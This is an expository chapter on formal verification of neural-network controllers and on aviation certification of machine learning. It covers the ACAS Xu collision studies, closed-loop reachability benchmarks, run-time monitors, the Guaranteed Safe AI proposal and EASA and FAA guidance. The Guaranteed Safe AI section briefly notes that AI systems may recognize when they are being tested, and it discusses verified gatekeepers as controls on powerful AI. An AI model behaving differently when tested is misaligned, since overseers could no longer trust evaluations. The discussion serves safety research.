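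Text introduces another gap between the requirement and the proof, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. In the language benchmark safeNLP, a proof covers a sentence only if the sentence's embedding, a list of 30 numbers, lies inside the verified box.

By a rough calculation that treats the 30 numbers in an embedding as independent, the smallest box around ten rewordings of a question has only about a 0.2% chance of containing an eleventh. Each of the eleventh rewording's numbers has a 9/11 chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the other ten, so the chance that all 30 do is (9/11)³⁰. For a box around a hundred rewordings, the chance of containing another is about 55%. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, so real boxes may do better, but a developer has to measure this on sentences that were not used to build the box. A larger box covers more rewordings,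 but it may also include sentences with a different meaning, for which the required answer is wrong.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for one of its parts. For example, nobody can define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car never touches a person" can be defined in terms of positions. Proving that property requires analysing the network together with the car it controls.

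### Many decisions in a row

In a closed loop, the network reads the state of the machine and issues a command, the machine moves, and the network reads the new state. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible starting states and computes a set that contains every state the machine can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

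The difficulty is that any looseness in one set carries over to the next. Suppose a cart is at position x, and a network with two neurons computes the command

u = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x),

which always equals −0.5x. The cart moves by u, so its distance from zero halves at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. An interval analysis finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 but forgets that u depends on x, so it puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its interval reaches from about −58 to 58.

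Modern tools avoid this error by keeping a formula that links the command to the state, but they still have to approximate the network and the machine's motion at every step. If each step made the set 1% too wide, the set would be about 145 times as wide as it should be after 500 steps, or ten seconds for a machine that receives a command every 0.02 seconds.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

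The original properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as φ3, concern single decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice throughout an encounter can still collide.

The setup makes the task as easy as possible for the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, about ten nautical miles. It counts as a near collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

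Their method rounds the state to a grid before the network reads it, leaving the weights unchanged. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so the program can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. The analysis works backwards:

1. Divide all near-collision states into cells, with positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. This gives 1,267,200 cells.
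2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Keep only those states in which the network would have given the necessary advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which makes the cell safe, or until the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin.
5. If the search reaches such a beginning, replay the encounter with the original network, without rounding. If the original avoids the collision, use a finer grid and start again.

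The program usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the intruder still hit the slow aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. But even at 100 feet per second, an aircraft can fly more than 4,600 feet before the fastest intruder covers ten nautical miles, so better advice would probably have prevented the collision. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in. Another collision followed a sudden switch in the advice from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

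The loop resembles counterexample-guided refinement, but the rounded system is a different system from the original, not an abstraction that includes everything the original can do. The collisions count as failures of the original networks because Bak and Tran replayed them on those networks. A proof that the rounded system is safe would apply only to an aircraft that rounds its inputs.

Bak and Tran obtained such a proof for cases where the aircraft using the networks flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, an aircraft using the original networks could collide with the other aircraft. The proof covers the distance between the aircraft only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 500-foot zone in less than half a second, so they could do so between checks. Bak and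 Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

Simulation would have found some of these collisions, but not the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches at constant altitude produced 17 collisions on average. Batches with shrinking vertical separation averaged 0.07, so most had none. In 150 million encounters with shrinking vertical separation, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any collision, whereas the backward search had found a collision at 964.

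These results are consistent with the proofs of φ3 and the other properties, which cover what a network does in small regions of its input space. A collision can develop outside those regions, over more than two minutes. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are weak evidence about later versions of the system. But they show that a set of properties chosen by people who knew the system well can all be true and still not rule out the collisions that the system is meant to prevent.

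### What current tools can prove about closed loops

An annual friendly competition covers closed loops in the way VNN-COMP covers single networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and read at most 12 numbers. One of the tools, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN to controllers. A selection of the results:

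| System and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot: avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, controller trained for robustness | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Double pendulum: stay within limits for 1 s | not settled | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
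| Quadrotor: reach and hold a height within 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | not settled |
| Airplane: stay within limits for 2 s | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | not settled | no result | not settled |

The tools can handle realistic equations of motion, but only for a few seconds and often only from a small set of starting states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property after shrinking the range of each starting position and speed to a hundredth of its width. With six such variables, that leaves a trillionth of the original set. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking each of four ranges to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the set.

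The docking benchmark remains unsolved, although its controller and motion are simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which rises with the distance between the spacecraft and so is not a fixed bound on each variable. Some starting states are also within 2% of the limit, which leaves little margin. The spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably.

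Two benchmarks show that a verdict can depend on things outside the network. In the first, a collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within given limits. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst. In the second benchmark, a network controls a pendulum. Three tools proved that the network meets its requirement when it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and with that timing the same network fails the requirement.

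The tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. How a controller was trained made a larger difference to speed. CORA took 412 seconds on the robot's ordinary controller and 2 seconds on one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### When the input comes from a camera

All these controllers read positions and speeds directly. If the input comes from a camera, a closed-loop proof also has to describe which pictures the camera can produce in each state. One approach is to train a second network to generate them. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself while taxiing. Their generator produces a picture from the aircraft's position and heading and a few numbers representing incidental variation.

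A verifier can analyse the combination f(g(s, z)), where g is the generator, f is the controller's network, s is the state and z is the variation. It then handles a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The combination also gives "every picture from this position" a precise meaning, which a region around a test image cannot do.

The proof then assumes that the generator can produce every picture the real camera might take, or one close enough. A safety margin can cover part of the difference. If every real picture lies within a distance δ of some generated one, and f has Lipschitz constant L, the network's outputs on the two pictures differ by at most Lδ. But developers can measure δ only on pictures they have. A generator trained on pictures of clear mornings may produce nothing close to a wet surface at dusk, and the proof provides no way to detect such a change in conditions.

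### Monitors and back-up controllers

No model covers everything, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the model's assumptions while the system runs. A run-time monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and hands control to a back-up system if the readings fall outside it. A car cannot simply switch off its controller in traffic, so the back-up must be able to bring the car to a safe state.

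A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Dalrymple and colleagues give no measured rates for either, but we can calculate what a critical system would need. At ten checks a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks interrupts the system about every 2.8 hours. If situations outside the model arise once in 1,000 hours, and each one the monitor misses is catastrophic, it can miss at most one in a million if the system is to stay below 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour. Showing this by testing, with 99% confidence, would take 4.6 million such situations without a miss. The test situations would also have to resemble those that arise in service, including ones nobody has thought of.

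A back-up controller can give a stronger guarantee if engineers can calculate when it can still rescue the system. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the back-up can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Before each step of 0.1 seconds, a short program calculates the effect of the worst command the network could give. If the car can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared, it covers at most 2.01 metres during the step and ends at no more than 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The network may therefore give any command if the obstacle is at least 43 metres away, and the back-up takes over if it is closer.

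This argument needs no proof about the network, so the network can be any size. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 proposal, describes a less restrictive version called black-box simplex, which predicts the effect of the network's commands over about the next two steps. It switches to the back-up only if the system would leave the region from which the back-up can recover.

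The guarantee still depends on road conditions. On ice, where deceleration might reach only 1 metre per second squared, stopping takes 200 metres. The program also needs the obstacle's position. If a camera and a neural network supply it and miss a pedestrian, the back-up misses the pedestrian too. The method works best against bad commands and offers little protection against bad perception, unless a separate sensor such as radar measures the distance.

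### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to far more capable AI systems. Their 17 contributors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, whose research agenda had cited the early work on neural network verification, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They argue that tests cannot rule out failures when attackers search for weaknesses, or when a system can recognize that it is being tested. What they call guaranteed safe AI needs three components:

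- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds for the specification and the world model.

They rank the options for each component. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or that provably follow from the laws of physics. A learned camera model like the one used for the taxiing aircraft would be near the bottom of this ranking. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

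The world model has the same role as an abstraction in network verification. It must allow everything that can happen, but it does not have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, it can represent a pedestrian by a set of possible movements, and the proof must then hold for all of them. This answers the complaint that the world is too complicated to predict. The more basic problem is showing that the model leaves nothing out. A verifier can prove that an abstraction includes all of a network's behaviour because it has the network's weights, but nobody has a complete formula for a street or a human body to compare the world model with.

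Dalrymple and colleagues include this uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, an ε of one in a million allows a 3.5% chance of failure every hour. Lowering that to 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an ε far too small for any feasible test to establish. Because the proof establishes that the property holds in the model, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the model is accurate.

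Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. The defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. This is an advantage, since a reviewer can ask what happens on ice only if the braking figure is visible, but a visible figure can still be wrong.

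The two sides also disagree about one of the proposal's examples, a machine that refuses to synthesize dangerous DNA. Critics object that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body. The defenders answer that a cautious rule needs much less. The machine could refuse to make any virus with a protein that might let it enter a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. The defenders acknowledge that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Their rule is also narrower than the original proposal's specification, which includes toxic chemicals, because a toxin need not come from a virus that enters cells.

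The defenders also consider the approach unpromising for chatbots, because "safe" conversation seems impossible to specify formally, and for problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. They see better prospects in electricity grids, supply chains and software. They argue that a guarantee can allow some risk. A proof that a temperature limit has at most a 1% chance of being exceeded would count.

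The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched. It aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

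Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration.

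A firewall is a much easier case than a car or a DNA synthesizer. Written standards define the messages it handles, so engineers can describe most of its environment exactly. The programme still aims to cover physical systems with neural controllers, and AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. As that happens, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For a power grid, that includes checking whether the model allows for two lines failing in the same storm.

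## What certification rules now ask for and where proofs count

Before a new airliner carries passengers, an aviation authority examines the developer's requirements, assumptions and evidence. The authorities' methods for software assume that people wrote each line of code to meet a requirement, but developers don't build neural networks that way. European and American authorities are working on guidance for neural networks, but so far they mainly want to allow them where a failure would do limited harm. They treat formal proof as one of several options.

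### How authorities approve ordinary airborne software

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the approaches of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For ordinary software, the two agree. Both accept DO-178C, a standard that an international committee wrote. The work starts from a safety assessment of the whole system, which determines how much harm a failure of the software could do. The worse the harm, the higher the design assurance level and the more objectives the developer has to meet:

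| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | every decision |
| C | major: discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | none |
| E | no effect on safety | 0 | none |

At levels A to C, the developer refines the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. Trace links run both ways, so a reviewer can find the code that implements a requirement and the requirement behind any piece of code. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find unintended code and gaps in the tests.

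The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption behind it. Some tests on the actual computer are still necessary because a proof about code does not cover the hardware.

Another companion document, DO-330, covers tools. A developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy for that use. The demands are highest for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft, such as a code generator, and lower for one that could only overlook an error, such as a verifier. Similarly, EASA (2026) says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

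This favours the checkable proofs described earlier. A large verifier that changes every year and calls a commercial solver would be awkward to qualify. A developer could instead qualify a short proof checker, and would then probably not have to qualify the verifier that produced the proof.

### Which objectives a trained network cannot meet

The code that runs a network can satisfy DO-178C, because "multiply this matrix by this vector" is a requirement that a programmer can implement and a reviewer can trace. The weights cannot meet the traceability objectives, which Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls irrelevant to machine learning. Full coverage is uninformative because it is too easy to reach.

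Traceability and coverage are meant to expose unintended behaviour, so a developer who cannot use them needs another way to look for it. Cofer divides the search into three parts. Generalization concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples, stability concerns small disturbances around those examples, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions. (Most of the verification literature uses "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability.)

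The difficulty mostly disappears at level D, where DO-178C treats the software almost as a black box. The developer tests it against its high-level requirements and does not need detailed design requirements or structural coverage. Cofer suggests adding a description of the operating conditions, the data sets and the basic architecture.

### The state of the new guidance

Three groups are writing successors or supplements to these rules for machine learning:

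| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | proposed June 2026; consultation ended 12 August | adds advanced automation and more kinds of learning |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | published November 2025; comments closed March 2026 | general requirements for trustworthy AI |
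| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft; target date 31 December 2026 | networks trained before use, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | published 2024 | principles, without detailed rules |

EASA's central idea is learning assurance. The developer follows a planned process to find and correct errors in the learning, and shows that the network performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives:

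| Subject | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and check the data against them |
| Training | Record how each version of the network came about, from raw data to final weights |
| Generalization | Give measurable bounds on how well performance carries over to new inputs |
| Robustness | Show acceptable behaviour under small disturbances and in adverse conditions |
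| Deployment | Show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer has not degraded it |

Statistics can bound how badly a network generalizes. If a network errs on 1% of 10,000 independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below about 2.5% at 99% confidence, provided the examples resemble those in service. Robustness guarantees can also help show that a network generalizes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of meeting its objectives, alongside run-time monitors and automatically generated tests, so an applicant may offer a proof but does not have to.

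EASA also expects explanations that are technically detailed for engineers and usable for pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention rule extraction, which NASA's contractors tried on the F-15 networks, as one way to produce them.

The concept papers are not law, but EASA applies them to individual projects through special conditions. It initially excludes networks in level A and B items and networks that learn in service. The proposed Issue 03 describes future operations in which the human user is "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026), which would include many unmanned aircraft.

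NPA 2025-07 would turn the general framework into regulation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is to adapt it to particular parts of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

### A joint standard and a disagreement about evidence

Applicants also need a technical standard that both authorities accept, as DO-178C is for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviewed the gaps in existing standards. The committee then began drafting ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324.

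The draft leaves DO-178C in place for the code and adds a layer above it for the trained model and the processing of its data. A developer sets requirements for this layer, manages the data, trains and verifies the model, and then checks that the implementation preserves the model's performance. The developer has to do that last check in the integrated system, because checking the hardware and software items separately can't establish whether the whole still behaves like the trained model.

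The committee has been slow to agree. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), report about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the date as the end of December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

The slides call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is questionable for a critical function. A network that is right on 99.9% of inputs may fail on the same kind of input every time, and some errors matter much more than others. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, gives the example of a camera system that guides a landing. Mistaking a motorway for a runway could be disastrous. Near the ground, the system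 must not miss an obstacle on the runway, but it hardly matters whether it identifies the obstacle as a car or a fire truck. A property can single out the dangerous error, which an overall accuracy score would count the same as a harmless one.

The FAA objects to the draft for a different reason. It thinks the standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. Kurd and Kelly drew the same distinction in 2003 between evidence about the process and evidence about the product. The FAA has told companies that it expects requirements, and evidence that the deployed system meets them, on six characteristics:

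- how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

None of the six requires a proof, but a verifier could supply strong evidence about the network's behaviour and its sensitivity to changes in the input, because both concern what the network computes over a set of inputs. A verifier could not show that the data are complete or estimate the network's error in use.

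In its roadmap, the FAA prefers to learn from real projects before writing general rules. It starts with networks that stay fixed after training and low-criticality functions, and it settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report (2026) of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

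### ForMuLA: formal methods on an industrial network

EASA tried out proof on a neural network from industry in ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a project with Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment. It published the report in April 2023. EASA wanted to know, among other things, which formal methods could serve as efficient means of compliance with its objectives.

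The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer does not directly affect an aircraft in flight. But an estimate that is much too high could leave a worn bearing in service.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) give the technical details in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. The network is deep and convolutional, and its requirements include stability and monotonicity. Stability is a form of the local safety described earlier. If the permitted change is ten hours, for instance, small sensor noise must not move an estimate of 200 hours outside the range from 190 to 210. Monotonicity means, roughly, that the predicted life should not get longer as the signs of wear grow.

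The team wanted these properties to hold for all inputs but verified them only around points in the test set. It wrote each local property as linear constraints for an existing verifier. To settle more cases, it also developed a two-step method that combines abstraction with a simulation-based search for violations.

Such proofs leave gaps between the points, as with local safety for the robot arm. Kirov and colleagues did not test whether the local properties adequately represent the global ones or calculate how large the error could be, and left both tasks to later work.

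EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, and that the tools need to handle larger networks. The tools have improved since then, partly on the bearing network, which became a benchmark in the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that CORA and nnenum attempted in 2025.

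### What the FAA has accepted, and on what evidence

The best-documented regulatory agreement concerns another Collins product, the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. In it, a compact network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Collins chose this function as a trial because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and procedure, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among this evidence. They present the project as showing that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. One of the three, Darren Cofer,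 works for Collins.

The agreement settles which evidence would satisfy the rules, but it does not approve the product. The company still has to produce that evidence for the equipment it wants to install. The agreement sets little precedent for critical functions, because level D does not include the objectives that are hardest for networks to meet.

EASA has applied its concept papers to applications from several manufacturers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems that warn of a runway overrun will probably come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

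### Where a proof would make the most difference

Neural networks are entering aviation at the levels where testing works best. Level C corresponds to a major failure, for which the usual target is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing that rate at 99% confidence takes 460,000 hours of failure-free testing, or 19 days with 1,000 copies running. Authorities do not accept such a test as a substitute for DO-178C, but it is feasible. Testing to the level A target of 10⁻⁹ is not feasible, so proof has the most to offer at that level, which neither EASA's initial policy nor the joint draft covers. A collision adviser like ACAS Xu, the field's standard test case, would probably also rank above level C and so fall outside the new guidance.

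Cofer argues that some networks could go as high as level A if they are simple enough. They would need a few well-defined numerical inputs with known limits, such as the readings for a fuel gauge. The developer would follow the full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

The size of the input space shows why Cofer separates these networks from ones that read camera images. If a program rounds each of five inputs to one of 1,000 values, there are 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that evaluates a small network 100 million times a second could try them all in about four months. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel, there are 2⁶²⁹¹⁴⁵⁶ possibilities, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Networks are also most useful for vision, because conventional programs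 can usually perform the simple functions with more memory or time.

Proof has already exposed unintended behaviour in a network of the simple kind. Cofer reports that a team used Marabou to examine a Boeing collision avoidance network. As intended, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the analysis found a case in which it did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. For such cases, Collins demonstrated a system with a second, conventional planner and a monitor that predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and chooses between them.

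### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC (2023) published a general standard, 24029-2, on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It sorts properties into stability, sensitivity, relevance (which inputs influence the output) and reachability. The methods it covers are solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. The standard gives developers and assessors a common vocabulary for describing a proof, but a regulator or customer has to decide whether a product needs a proof.

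ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, data management and the argument that the resulting system is safe enough. Like other ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe formal proof. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Act's requirements apply to aircraft through EASA's own rules, and EASA issued NPA 2025-07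 for this purpose.

### An assurance case for a collision adviser

Under all these frameworks, someone must still decide whether the proofs, tests and documents together show that the system is safe. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision. It starts with a *claim* about the system, gives an *argument* for why that claim follows from smaller ones, and supports each of the smallest claims with *evidence*. Forsberg and colleagues suggest organizing such cases around three properties: developers have captured what the product should do, the product does it, and it causes no harm.

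For a network like those in ACAS Xu, the top claim might be that an aircraft following its advice does not come dangerously close to another. An outline could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangerous situations | hazard analysis, expert review, simulated encounters | judgement and testing |
| The network meets each requirement in exact arithmetic | proofs that an independent program has checked | proof |
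| Rounding on the aircraft's computer cannot reverse a decision | error bounds, tests on that computer | proof and testing |
| A whole sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart | closed-loop analysis | proof within a model |
| The model matches real aircraft, sensors and pilots | flight data, expert review | testing and judgement |
| A back-up takes over when conditions leave the model | tests of the monitor | testing |

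For the early ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues supplied much of the evidence for the second row. Bak and Tran later showed that the claim in the fourth row was false. Without a written argument, a reader could easily take the proofs for the second row as support for the fourth.

The step from the six supporting claims to the top one is a judgement, because someone has to decide that nothing is missing, such as an encounter with two intruders at once. Proving one claim strengthens the whole case only modestly if the rest stays the same. If each of the six claims independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 94.1%. Making one claim certain raises this to 95.1%.

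Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized assurance cases for inviting confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook signs that it isn't. She would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous. One example that supports her criticism is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

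Defenders of assurance cases answer that every approval depends on an argument, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. DO-178C also relies on an argument, but leaves most of it unstated. The Nimrod inquiry itself recommended making safety cases better and shorter rather than abolishing them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, want authors to search actively for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. This helps only if the authors or an independent reviewer search seriously, and a developer under pressure to deliver has reasons not to.

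Formal verification reduces the bias for any property someone has written down, because a complete verifier searches for violations regardless of what its user hopes to find. People still choose the properties, and the ten properties for ACAS Xu did not cover collisions that develop over a whole encounter.
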